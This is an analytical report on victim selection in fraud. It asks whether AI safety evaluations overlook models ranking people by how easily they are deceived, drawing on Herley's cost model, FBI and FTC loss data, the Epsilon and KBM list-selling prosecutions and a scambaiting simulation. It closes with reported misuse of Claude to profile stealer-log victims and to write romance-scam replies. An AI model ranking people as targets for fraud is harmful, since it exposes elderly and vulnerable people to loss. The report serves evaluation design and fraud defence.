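# Victim selection: whether AI safety tests overlook the ability to find people who are easy to deceive

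## What victim selection is and how it differs from writing harmful content

Victim selection is the part of a fraud in which the fraudster decides whom to approach, by ranking or filtering a group of people by how likely each one is to go along with a deception or how much money each would probably lose. AI assistants could in principle do this work, because they can now read a file on several hundred people and sort it by almost any description a user gives them. But the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities have mostly looked at the phishing emails, scam scripts and manipulative conversations that a model can produce.

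One user might ask an assistant for a letter telling the reader that he has won a lottery and must pay a fee to collect the prize. Another might supply 500 names with a few lines about each person and ask the assistant to sort them by who seems lonely and trusting. The letter is plainly deceptive, but the sorted list contains no deceptive sentences, and a charity planning home visits might want the same list. The list may still be more useful to a fraudster, because scam letters are easy to find and one letter will do for all 500 people, while it is much harder to find out which twenty are worth calling.

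### The steps of a fraud

A fraud against an individual usually involves four jobs: choosing the person, tailoring the message, holding the conversation and taking the money. Choosing the person, or victim selection, determines who receives a message. Tailoring adapts the message to a person the fraudster has already chosen, for instance by mentioning her church or her late husband. The two are easy to confuse because both draw on personal information, but a fraudster can do either without the other, by sending a crude letter to a well-chosen list of people or a highly personal one to somebody who will never pay.

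Real operations sometimes choose their victims after they start talking to them. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which an operator builds an online relationship and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They divide the scam into a Hook (first contact with large numbers of people), a Line (weeks or months of building trust) and a Sinker (taking the money). Most selection happens during the Hook and the early Line. Operators ask each new contact about work, family, hobbies and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue with that person.

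The operators do all this filtering because of the cost of labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, and weeks of friendly messages to somebody with no savings are wasted. Gressel and colleagues distinguish two things the operators screen for: financial capacity, which they infer from a person's occupation, lifestyle or assets, and susceptibility to manipulation, of which loneliness is one sign. Selection can use the replies people give after contact, or data about them before any contact. Sorting the file of 500 names is the second kind, and if a model could do it well, the compounds would need less labour for early conversations.

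Researchers divide AI-enabled fraud into stages in different ways, and victim selection is more visible in some frameworks than in others. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), lists six stages: planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. Deciding on victims falls under planning, and looking for a target's weak points falls under intelligence gathering. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), a benchmark for groups of AI agents on social platforms, covers what its developers call the full fraud life cycle. They name public lures, private trust-building and final transfers as parts of that cycle, but not choosing the victim. This makes sense when the lure is public, because victims largely select themselves by answering it.

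### Susceptibility

Susceptibility is the probability that a given person complies with a given deceptive approach at a given time. Susceptibility profiling is the attempt to estimate that probability for named or identifiable people from data about them. The everyday term "gullible people" describes only the person, but susceptibility also depends a good deal on the approach and the timing.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, suggest that the type of scam affects who is deceived. After adjusting for population size, FTC (2025) found that people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech support scam, where the fraudster pretends to fix a computer, and 39% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam. Younger adults were more likely to report losses to job scams, investment scams and online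 shopping fraud. If these reports even roughly reflect who actually falls for each scam, a list that ranks people well for one kind of scam could rank them badly for another.

The clearest example of choosing the right moment is the recovery scam, in which someone offers to get back money lost to an earlier fraud. A person who had no use for such an offer before the fraud may pay for it a month after losing his savings. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 10,516 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 about recovery scams connected with cryptocurrency.

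Susceptibility is also different from age. The FTC found that older adults reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults, and that about 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss at all. When they did lose money they lost more, with a median of $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over. The agency suggests that older people may be better at avoiding a loss when a fraudster approaches them, or readier to report an attempt that failed, or both. The data cannot decide between these, because the rate at which a group reports losses is a product of several things:

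reported-loss rate = chance of an approach × chance of complying with it × chance of reporting the loss

Only the middle term is susceptibility. If fraudsters call older people more often, older people will report more losses even if they are no easier to deceive than anyone else.

Fraudsters have a financial reason to call older people more often. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, notes that baby boomers, now between 62 and 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, against 11% for millennials. Investigators quoted in ABC11's *FBI says older Americans lost $8B to scams last year* (2026) say that scammers are after investment accounts and home equity. A fraudster's expected gain from one approach is the chance of deceiving the person multiplied by the amount that person would lose. A 1% chance at $200,000 is worth $2,000, while a 10% chance at $5,000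 is worth only $500. He may therefore rationally prefer the wealthy sceptic. A list of rich people can help him choose victims, but it contains no information about who is easy to deceive.

In law and social care, vulnerability is usually a status given to people who have care needs or cannot protect their own interests, and to whom others owe some protection. Someone with dementia may have that status but be hard to defraud because her daughter handles the accounts. A healthy 45-year-old engineer going through a divorce does not have it, yet he may be highly susceptible to one particular romance scam for about six months. A safeguard that covers only people who are legally vulnerable would leave him out.

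### Reported losses among older Americans

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's complaint center in 2025, 37% more than the year before. They reported losing $7.748 billion, an increase of 59%. The average came to about $38,500, and 12,444 of the complainants lost more than $100,000. Investment fraud alone accounted for $3.5 billion. The FBI's figures for all age groups show the amount per complaint rising steadily with age:

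| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

A steady climb from the twenties onward looks more like the effect of growing savings than of declining judgement late in life, though the table cannot separate the two.

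The totals need careful interpretation, partly because complainants do not have to give their age. More than a fifth of all complaints, with roughly $4 billion in losses, do not include it. Some people file twice, and some people over 60 file on behalf of a business. The total also includes crimes such as data breaches and extortion, where the criminal may not have deceived the victim. Nearly half of the rise in older people's complaints came from phishing and spoofing, which accounted for only $77 million of their reported losses.

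A larger problem is that most victims never report the fraud to any authority. The FTC keeps a separate database and has tried to account for unreported losses, as the journalist Rijo (2026) describes in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC estimates they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Novak gives the lower bound as $13.5 billion).

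The agency's range for 2024 is so wide because nobody knows what share of large losses goes unreported. Its calculation relies on a study that matched customer records from nine fraud cases against consumer complaints. In cases with an average loss under $1,000, 2.0% of the victims had complained; in cases with a higher average, 6.7% had. Dividing the reported losses by those rates gives $195.9 billion for all ages and $81.5 billion for older adults. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size made up 93% of all the money that people reported losing. If all of those large losses were already in the database, the estimate for older adults would fall to $10.1 billion.

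Unreported fraud may also distort the picture of who the victims are. Someone else, such as an adult child or a carer, filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, a far higher share than in any other age group. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Presumably other people of that age lost as much but had no relative to notice. They would be attractive targets for a fraudster, and complaint data probably cover them least well.

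Complaints also cannot show how often AI helps select victims. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI. In 2025, it applied that label to 3,143 complaints involving people aged 60 and over, with losses of $352 million. A victim may notice a cloned voice or a fake video but has no way of knowing that a model put their name near the top of a list.

### Uplift and a testable question

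If complaints cannot settle the matter, tests of the models might. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm. Many of these evaluations are content-focused, meaning they score the text, dialogue or advice a model produces while the target is fixed in advance or absent. For example, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether models will run an advance-fee scam on a marketplace. Models play both sides of every conversation, so there is no population of people to choose from.

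Evaluators want to know a model's uplift, which is the gain in harmful success with the model over the best means available without it. A model that repeats what any search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Mai and colleagues graded whether each response went beyond a stand-in for web search that fraud experts had calibrated, and 67.5% of responses did not. They concluded that current text models give relatively minimal uplift for fraud unless the user makes extensive efforts to get around the safeguards. Their two grades measure how usable a response is and how much information it brings together, not whether the people a model singled out would have paid.

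The right comparison for a model's victim selection is the cheap methods fraudsters already use to find likely victims, not web search. Fraudsters can buy a lead list, which names people the seller expects to respond, often because they have fallen for a fraud before. They can also write to everybody and see who answers, as the romance-baiting compounds do. The questions are whether a model's ranking finds more people who would comply than these methods do, and whether any current test measures this.

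A hypothetical example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that 10 of the 500 people on the file would comply with a scam, and the fraudster has time to call 50. Random calls would find one of the ten on average. Suppose a simpler method finds three and the model's ranking finds six. The model's lift, which is the success rate among the people selected divided by the rate in the whole population, is then six. Lift alone overstates what the model adds, because the simpler method already has a lift of three. The uplift is three more victims for the same 50 calls. If the simpler method had also found six, the uplift would be zero, and evaluators would have lost very little by leaving selection out of their tests.

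## Theory: what a better list of targets is worth to a fraudster

Finding six victims instead of three in 50 calls is worth a lot to a fraudster if calls are expensive. If he can call all 500 people for almost nothing, he will find all ten victims without ranking anyone. The value of victim selection therefore depends on what it costs to contact each person, and most discussion of this goes back to a 2012 paper on email fraud.

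### Herley's model

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated the choice of victims as a classification problem. Some people are viable, meaning that a fraudster would get money from them if he approached them. He can't be certain who is viable, but he can score each person on what he can observe. A true positive is a viable person he approaches, and a false positive is a non-viable person he approaches. Viability requires more than susceptibility. A man who believes the story but has no savings, or whose bank blocks the transfer, is a false positive.

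Each false positive costs the fraudster labour, so he needs enough true positives to cover the waste. The base rate is the share of viable people in the whole population, and the hit rate is their share among the people he approaches, so lift is the hit rate divided by the base rate. He makes a profit when:

hit rate × takings per victim > cost per approach

In Herley's model, a fraudster who approaches everyone profits on average if d > C / (G + C), where d is the share of people who are viable targets, C is the cost of an approach and G is the gain from a success after subtracting that cost. If 1% of people are viable, G has to be more than 99 times C. If an approach costs nothing, the fraudster profits as long as anyone is viable, which is roughly a spammer's position.

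A fraudster with a ranking can start at the top and stop when the expected return from the next person no longer covers the cost of approaching them. He will miss many viable people, because those lower down the list are mixed in with too many non-viable ones. Herley calculated the effect for a ranking that places a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, with a success worth nine times the cost of a failure. When 10% of people are viable, the fraudster approaches about a quarter of the population and reaches 82% of the viable people. When 1% are viable, he approaches 1.6% of the population and reaches 34% of the viable people. A tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

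When viable targets are very rare, a more accurate ranking lets a fraudster profitably reach many more of them, which is the main theoretical reason to worry about an AI model that ranks people well. Suppose one person in 100,000 is viable, so that a country of 200 million people contains 2,000 viable targets, and a success is worth 100 times the cost of a failure. Herley's curves imply that a fraudster would maximise his profit by reaching about four of these targets with the 90% ranking, about 70 with a 95% ranking and about 640 with a 99% ranking.

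Herley doubted that fraudsters could build such rankings. A 99% ranking might require hundreds of known victims to learn from, but a fraudster whose victims are rare has few examples, and his competitors have no reason to share theirs. A language model might make this less of an obstacle, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about people and scams and does not need the fraudster's own records. Tests would be needed to show whether its guesses are accurate enough.

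Wrong estimates are also expensive. Herley imagines a fraudster who believes his ranking is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate, and who overestimates the base rate tenfold and the gain fivefold. His takings are almost 7,000 times smaller than he expected. Even a fraudster with correct estimates can run out of money before he finds a victim. If each approach costs $20 and a success is worth 1,000 times that, the most profitable strategy leaves a 37% chance that he spends $20,000 without finding one. A fraudster with little capital should therefore be choosier than the break-even condition implies.

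### Messages that make victims select themselves

The title of Herley's paper refers to an easy way of selecting victims without any data about them. Sending the first email in an advance-fee scam costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes hours. The scammer cannot observe gullibility, so he sends a story that only very gullible people will answer. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country, although "Nigerian scam" was by then a familiar phrase. A more plausible email would attract more people who would eventually pay, but also many who would take up the scammer's time and then back out.

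There is little evidence for this explanation. Herley counted how often the emails mention Nigeria but had no data on which emails succeed, as Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out. The Nigerian emails may come from newcomers who lack the means to do anything better and mostly fail, while a smaller number of plausible emails earn more. The break-even condition holds whichever explanation is correct.

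If Herley is right, tests of AI-written phishing may be measuring the wrong thing. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) suggests that researchers should perhaps stop scoring how fluent an email is and test whether a model can write suspicious messages that filter for the most susceptible readers. Such a test would still assess the model's writing, but would score it by who replies.

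### A worked example

Suppose a fraudster has the names of 100,000 people, 1% of whom would pay him $1,000, and each approach costs $20 in labour. Approaching everyone would cost him $2 million and bring in $1 million, so he would lose $1 million. To make a profit, he needs more than 2% of the people he approaches to pay.

If the fraudster has a ranking with a lift of 5 in its top tenth, 5% of those 10,000 people would pay, so each is worth $50 on average. After costs, he makes $30 per person, or $300,000 in total. The ranking does not have to be exceptionally good to achieve this. It still leaves half of the people who would pay outside the top tenth, and under Herley's assumptions this lift corresponds to ranking a payer above a non-payer about 82% of the time.

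If AI cuts the cost of an approach to $0.50, the fraudster earns more by ignoring the ranking and approaching everyone. Approaching only the top tenth earns him $49.50 a head, or $495,000 in total, while approaching all 100,000 people earns him $9.50 a head, or $950,000. The 90,000 people outside the top tenth include 500 who would pay, so each of the 90,000 brings in $5.56 on average, which is well above the $0.50 cost of approaching them.

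However, anyone the fraudster approaches may report him, and he may then lose an account or attract police attention. If that risk costs him $12 per approach on average, his total cost per approach is $12.50, and only the selected tenth is profitable.

| Cost per approach | Profit from approaching all 100,000 | Profit from approaching the top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (human labour) | −$1,000,000 | $300,000 |
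| $0.50 (AI conversation) | $950,000 | $495,000 |
| $12.50 (AI conversation plus detection risk) | −$250,000 | $375,000 |

The $12 is only an illustration, and the ranking's value depends on the cost of each approach. Below $5.56, the fraudster should contact everyone, so the ranking is worthless to him. Above that, its value rises to a peak of $400,000 at $10, where approaching everyone just breaks even, and then falls to zero at $50, where even the top tenth is no longer profitable. Cheaper contact can therefore raise or lower the value of a ranking. This list would become worth buying if the cost fell from $60 to $20, but useless if it then fell to $0.50.

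### The argument that cheap contact makes selection obsolete

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that language models change Herley's trade-off. In their account, the labour of persuading people after they reply limits human-run scams. One scammer with a laptop can now hold hundreds or thousands of these conversations at once, so he has much less reason to deter sceptical people with an absurd first email. They also expect the pool of victims to grow, because more people will fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for a Nigerian prince. Each approach then takes less labour and a larger share of people can be deceived, and both changes favour approaching everyone.

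Later measurements support the part about cost. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), sending an email cost about one cent and running the AI model added about four cents. Phishing with AI was profitable under most of the conditions the researchers considered, though they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Whole conversations are now cheap too. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, where the buyers were AI models, running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar argument about cyberattacks on organisations, many of which were previously not worth an attacker's time.

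Scam compounds were slower to save money by using AI. In interviews that ended in 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models. That comparison will have shifted as model prices fell, and it applies only to forced labour.

People who run public programmes face a similar choice between reaching more people and choosing them better. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) examines this choice with a prediction-access ratio, which is the value of slightly expanding a programme divided by the value of slightly improving its predictions. If an intervention helps almost everyone, helping two people does more good than identifying the one who would benefit most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) extends the ratio to programmes that look for the people in greatest need, and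 uses it to work out how much improvement in prediction is worth paying for. A fraudster whose conversations cost almost nothing likewise gains more from approaching more people than from choosing them better, as long as the extra approaches do him no harm.

### What stays scarce

The reply to Schneier and Raghavan is that fraudsters have expenses other than conversation. Herley's model includes no penalty for being caught, because he considered the risk of arrest negligible for internet crime, but fraudsters can still lose web domains and bank accounts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that one industry group's count of phishing attacks fell suddenly in 2023 after Freenom, a service that gave away web domains, shut down. The count then stayed roughly level, even though ChatGPT was widely available. They infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Phishing complaints from older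 Americans have risen sharply since, so this is better evidence that infrastructure matters than that AI does not.

Moving the money is another constraint. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, studied criminals who break into American bank accounts. Banks can usually reverse a transfer out of a victim's account, so the criminal sends the money to a mule, often an unwitting recruit, who keeps a commission and forwards the rest irreversibly. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule bears the loss. Stolen logins sold for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, and Florêncio and Herley attribute the low price to a shortage of mules. If they are right, stealing more logins would not have produced more fraud.

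The argument applies less directly when the victim sends the money himself. Banks often refuse to refund such payments, so the criminal has less need of a mule to protect himself against a reversal. He still needs accounts to receive the money, and We Fight Fraud, a British consultancy, still describes mules as important to how organised crime groups turn fraud into cash.

When a fraudster can receive only a limited number of payments, it makes more sense for him to rank people by expected loss than by susceptibility alone. Suppose that, in the example with $0.50 approaches, banks close the fraudster's accounts after 200 payments. Without a ranking, he would approach about 20,000 people, at a cost of $10,000. With a ranking by susceptibility, he would approach about 4,000 people from the top tenth, at a cost of $2,000. This saves him $8,000, which is small compared with his takings of $200,000.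 If he could instead find 200 people who would each pay $3,000 rather than $1,000, he would take $600,000.

Losses vary enough between scams to affect what a better list of targets is worth. Victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gressel and colleagues, while the delivery fee in the marketplace scam was $70. In *A World of Deceit*, a study of scam centres around the world, Amerhauser and Goodwin (2026) observe that a personal relationship lets a criminal network take more money from a single victim.

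All 145 insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists handle the final stage of these large scams, when the victim hands over a large sum. The researchers expect humans to keep that job even if AI takes over the earlier conversation, because a mistake at the end can waste weeks of work. Herley's calculation then applies to the handover, where a false positive is somebody who reaches the specialist and does not pay. But by then the fraudster has weeks of messages to judge the person by, which are probably more informative than anything in a data file. Automating the conversation may therefore move selection to a later stage without removing the need for it. The value of a list drawn up before contact would then depend on how it compares with automated small talk as a way of finding promising targets.

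### A simulation of scammers and decoys

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who must work out whether he is talking to a genuine victim or a decoy. The decoys are AI agents that pose as victims to learn which accounts the scammer uses to receive money. Each conversation lasts up to 25 turns. After every turn, the scammer sees a signal that looks genuine, ambiguous or suspicious and updates his belief using Bayes' rule. He can then continue, probe or quit. He gains 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for each turn spent on a decoy and loses 20 for quitting. He starts with 50 receiving accounts and loses one whenever a decoy captures its details.

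The scammer abandoned 14% of conversations at the original cost per turn and none when the researchers cut that cost to a quarter. This result follows from Schneier and Raghavan's argument, since a scammer has little reason to screen anyone out when conversations cost almost nothing. But a scammer who never quits also gives more account details to decoys, and all 16 simulated campaigns ended because he ran out of accounts.

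That limit cancelled the benefit of cheaper conversation. When each turn cost an eighth as much, average earnings per conversation rose from 29 to 40 points, but the accounts lasted for 543 conversations instead of 758, so total earnings stayed at about 22,000 points. Making decoys one-eighth as common in the simulation had a far larger effect. Earnings per conversation rose from 27 to 52 points and the accounts lasted for 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077, so the total rose about sevenfold. A list that kept out decoys would also give the scammer a better mix of people, and compiling one is a form of victim selection.

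The result depends on the assumptions. The researchers gave the scammer 50 accounts and the defenders 1,000 email identities, and they acknowledge that this is why the accounts always run out first. They also made all the genuine victims alike, so the simulation cannot show how much a scammer would gain by ranking real people by susceptibility.

### How much people differ

A base rate of 1% can describe very different populations. In one, 1,000 of the 100,000 people are certain to pay and the rest never will. In another, every person has a 1% chance of paying, depending on whether the call comes on a bad day. A fraudster who approaches everyone will collect about 1,000 payments from either population. In the first, a perfect ranking would put all the payers at the top. In the second, everyone is equally likely to pay, so no ranking can achieve a lift above one, however much data the fraudster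 has.

Real populations presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose people's chances of paying are spread evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%. Even with a perfect ranking, the top tenth would have an average chance of 1.45%, or a lift of 1.45. Each person in it would be worth an average of $14.50 to the fraudster, less than the $20 an approach costs in human labour, so no AI model could make that scam profitable by choosing better targets.

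How much people differ in susceptibility therefore limits the lift a ranking can achieve, and the information available about them determines how close it can get to that limit. An average success rate doesn't measure either one. Approaching the same people more than once would help to measure the differences, because if they are large, the same people would be deceived repeatedly. Complaint data provide some evidence that people differ in susceptibility, but the data also depend on how often fraudsters call them.

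Differences between people can also work against the fraudster, if different people are susceptible to different scams. In Herley's model, a fraudster who would reach 34% of viable people with one scam reaches 21% if those people are divided equally between two scams, and 2% if they are divided between twenty. He would need a separate ranking for each scam, and learning twenty rankings from his own victims would be very difficult. A language model could produce twenty about as easily as one, though they might all be poor.

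Choosing rich targets can raise a fraudster's takings as much as choosing credulous ones. An evaluation that counted only the money lost by a model's chosen targets therefore could not show whether the model had found credulous people or rich ones.

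## Case records: how fraudsters have chosen victims, before and with AI

Fraudsters were buying ranked lists of likely victims years before anyone could ask an AI model for one. The best-documented seller is Epsilon Data Management, an American marketing company. In a settlement with the US Justice Department, Epsilon admitted that its staff sold data on more than 30 million people to clients running mail frauds between 2008 and 2017. The court papers describe how the company chose the names, who bought them and what happened to some of the people on the lists.

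### Epsilon's lists

The Justice Department's *Information* (2021), which charged Epsilon with conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, describes an ordinary marketing business with one corrupt part. Epsilon's data practice had about 2,000 clients at any time. Each client supplied records of its dealings with customers. Epsilon's models combined those records with other clients' data to find people likely to respond to the client's next mailing.

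Epsilon's Direct to Consumer Unit, a small division that brought in about 1% of the company's revenue, did this for firms that sold things by post. Dozens of its clients were frauds, and the staff who served them knew it. Some sent letters telling people they had won a large prize and only had to pay a small fee to collect it. Others wrote as a psychic who claimed to have had a vision about the reader. The letters looked personal but were mass-produced, and people who paid received nothing of value. The staff called these clients "opportunistic" and the people who received their letters "opportunity seekers", many of whom were elderly or vulnerable.

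The unit took on one astrology business as a client in 2008, gave it details of hundreds of thousands of people, and dropped the business only when a federal court barred it from mail fraud in November 2014. In October 2015, an Epsilon employee offered a prospective client a model built on the closed firm's list of victims. The following February, two employees used the same firm's data in a model for other fraudulent clients.

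In April 2017 a sweepstakes business approached the unit. It had Gmail addresses, a private mailbox for an office and a company name less than 60 days old, yet it claimed more than 178,000 customers. An employee listed these warning signs in a message to the manager, and told the person handling the account to limit how much the client could owe. The unit sold the client 5,000 names in May. In July the client said it had stopped mailing, and the same employee joked that either the first mailing had missed its financial targets or the owners had gone to jail. Shortly afterwards the client asked for more data, and Epsilon arranged a list of another 24,000 people.

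In January 2021, Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, which the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) divided into a $22.5 million penalty and $127.5 million for victims. Prosecutors would drop the charge if the company kept to the terms for 30 months. Two employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, went to trial. Reger had built the unit and later oversaw it as a senior vice president, and Lytle had recruited clients for it. According to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*, a jury found in May 2024 that both men knew they were supplying fraudsters. That September, the court sentenced Reger to 120 months in prison and Lytle to 48. By then, the compensation fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims.

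Both men have appealed. At a hearing in January 2026, the appeal judges questioned the conspiracy case against Epsilon's former business manager, presumably Lytle (Konieczny, 2026, *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*). The appeal concerns the two men's guilt and does not affect Epsilon's own admissions about how it made and sold the lists.

### How response modelling finds susceptible people

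Response modelling starts with people who have already answered a mailing. Broadly, a statistical model finds how their past purchases and behaviour differ from those of people who did not answer, and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the people who answered. The company then sells the names with the highest scores.

This scoring doesn't require anyone to define gullibility. The people with the highest scores for a seed catalogue will mostly be gardeners, while those with the highest scores for a fake prize notice will be people who are likely to pay a fee for a prize that does not exist. A person's predicted response to a fraudulent letter is the same thing as their susceptibility to it. Epsilon's staff spoke of responsive buyers and opportunity seekers, but a government lawyer, in the Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder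 Fraud Schemes*, described the people on the lists as those "most susceptible" to the frauds.

A response model can also select older or ill people without data on anyone's age or health. If older people answered earlier letters, the model will rank people who shop and donate like them near the top of the list. Epsilon sold fraudsters data that came partly from legitimate businesses and charities, including some with many elderly customers and members. Some of the marketers Epsilon later cut off had mailed people false or unlawful promises of cures and treatments. People who send money for a miracle cure are presumably often ill, so a list of those who responded probably includes many ill people, even if none of them disclosed a diagnosis.

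Herley expected fraudsters to have too few known victims to build accurate rankings, and no reason to pool them. Epsilon removed both obstacles because it could learn from the customers of all its clients, so the fraudsters did not need to cooperate or even know of one another. According to the charging document, doing business with the frauds also improved the lists Epsilon could build for legitimate clients, so the fraudulent clients may have been worth more to the company than the 1% of revenue they brought in.

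In the astrology business's approach, choosing victims is also unusually easy to distinguish from tailoring messages to them. The business sent the same form letter to tens of thousands of people, so any advantage it got from Epsilon came from the choice of recipients. An evaluator who examined only the letter would have found crude writing falsely presented as personal.

### People who paid again and again

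Figures from the trial give limited evidence of how much people differ in susceptibility, a question the previous section left open. According to the Justice Department's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, one client bought nearly 100 lists and used them to take more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people. The average loss was only about $109 per person, but more than 12,000 of them, roughly one in 18, fell for the same scheme more than 20 times.

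Most people who received the letters probably never paid, while most victims paid a few times and a small group paid in response to almost every letter. Chance alone is a poor explanation for one victim in 18 paying more than 20 times. If all recipients got the same number of letters and were equally likely to pay each time, the average recipient would have to pay at least 14 times to produce that figure. Almost every recipient would then pay at least once, which is unlikely for any postal fraud.

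The fraudsters probably caused part of this pattern themselves. People who paid a sweepstakes fee then received many similar letters, so they had more chances to pay than people who threw the first one away. But someone making a twentieth payment has received nothing of value for the previous nineteen, which is hard to attribute to a single lapse in judgment. The court records do not show why these people kept paying. Some may have had dementia, and others may have felt they had already spent too much to stop.

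The compensation payments also suggest that the same people may have been paying several frauds at once. The payments averaged about $600 per person, more than five times what the average victim lost to that one client. But the fund paid only people whose losses it could establish, and it may have missed many who sent a single small cheque.

If a small group pays repeatedly, the simplest way to find good targets is to look up who has paid before. A fraudster can write to the people on a list of earlier victims, or use the list to build a response model that finds strangers who resemble them. Epsilon's staff did the latter with the closed astrology firm's list. Shutting down a fraud does not end the harm, partly because the list remains useful for as long as the people on it, and people like them, can be reached by post.

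### KBM and the price of a name

Five months after Epsilon's agreement with prosecutors, KBM Group, another large marketing firm, reached a similar one. KBM, owned by the advertising company WPP, ran a cooperative database, in which member businesses pool customer information and can license names from the pool. In June 2021 the Justice Department announced that both companies had acknowledged selling lists to sweepstakes and astrology frauds whose victims were disproportionately elderly or otherwise vulnerable.

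| | Epsilon | KBM |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the sales | July 2008 to July 2017 | January 2012 to December 2018 |
| Part of the company responsible | Direct to Consumer Unit | Merchant Services unit |
| People whose data it sold to frauds | More than 30 million | Millions |
| Criminal penalty | $22.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Compensation for victims | $127.5 million | $33.5 million |

The Justice Department's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC* records that the court dismissed the case after KBM met its obligations in December 2023. In the department's *Joint Notice of Agreement and Motion for Deferral of Prosecution* (2021), prosecutors said they had considered "the pervasiveness of the misconduct within KBM"; Epsilon's agreement has no equivalent phrase. To remedy the misconduct, KBM removed the fraudsters' data from its shared database and changed how it paid commission to its staff.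 Removing the data matters because a fraudster who belongs to such a database adds their victims to the pool, where other members can find them.

The two companies' compensation money totals $161 million. The Justice Department expected the joint programme to pay as many as one million people, according to its *Consumer Data Victim Compensation*.

The journalist Heygate quotes a list broker's estimate that smaller clients would have paid around $60 to $70 for 1,000 names from iBehavior, the KBM database involved in the case. At six or seven cents, each name would have cost much less than printing and posting a letter.

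Even an unremarkable ranking can justify such a price. Suppose a letter costs 60 cents to send, 0.3% of randomly chosen people would fall for it, and each victim is worth $109. A random mailing brings in 33 cents per letter and loses money. If the fraudster pays seven cents a name for a list with a lift of three, meaning the people on it are three times as likely to fall for the letter, each letter costs him 67 cents and brings in 98 cents. The postage and response rate are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the follow-up letters that would bring in part of the $109.

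The lift of Epsilon's lists is unknown, because neither the charges nor the department's announcements include a response rate or a comparison with people picked at random. The best evidence that the lists worked is that fraudsters kept buying them, in one case nearly 100 times. A buyer who tracks his income from each mailing would probably not do that if the lists were no better than the telephone directory. The 2017 sweepstakes client is weaker evidence, because although it came back for a larger list after its first 5,000 names, it had stopped mailing in between. An employee suggested that its first results were disappointing, but only as a joke.

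### Stolen browsing data and "victim prioritization"

The published case closest to AI-assisted victim selection appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes some of the misuse the company has found of its AI model, Claude. A member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to analyse stealer logs, which are files of personal data that malware copies from infected computers. The hacker connected Claude to the files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside data and tools. The system sorted the websites in each log into categories such as social media and gaming, counted how often the computer's user visited them, and profiled that person's behaviour.

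Anthropic called this "victim prioritization", but the rankings it describes put one person's favourite sites in order, which could help a fraudster decide what to write to that person. Choosing between two people would require comparing how much money they have or how readily they believe strangers, and the report mentions no such comparison. The hacker also had Claude search the browsing patterns for security weaknesses. That might show which computers would be easy to break into, but it has little to do with how easily their owners could be deceived.

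A hacker could perhaps use these profiles to choose victims. Regular visits to a cryptocurrency exchange suggest savings, and frequent use of sweepstakes sites might indicate susceptibility. Nobody has shown that this hacker did so. Anthropic believed the profiles would allow more sophisticated targeting in later attacks, but it observed only a demonstration on a forum and reported no later attack or victim who lost money.

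The report's section on AI-enhanced fraud describes three other cases, and none is about choosing victims. One was a store that checked whether stolen credit cards still worked, and another sold false identities. The third was a Telegram bot that wrote replies for romance scammers in conversations they had already begun. It had more than 10,000 users a month and advertised Claude as its emotionally intelligent model.

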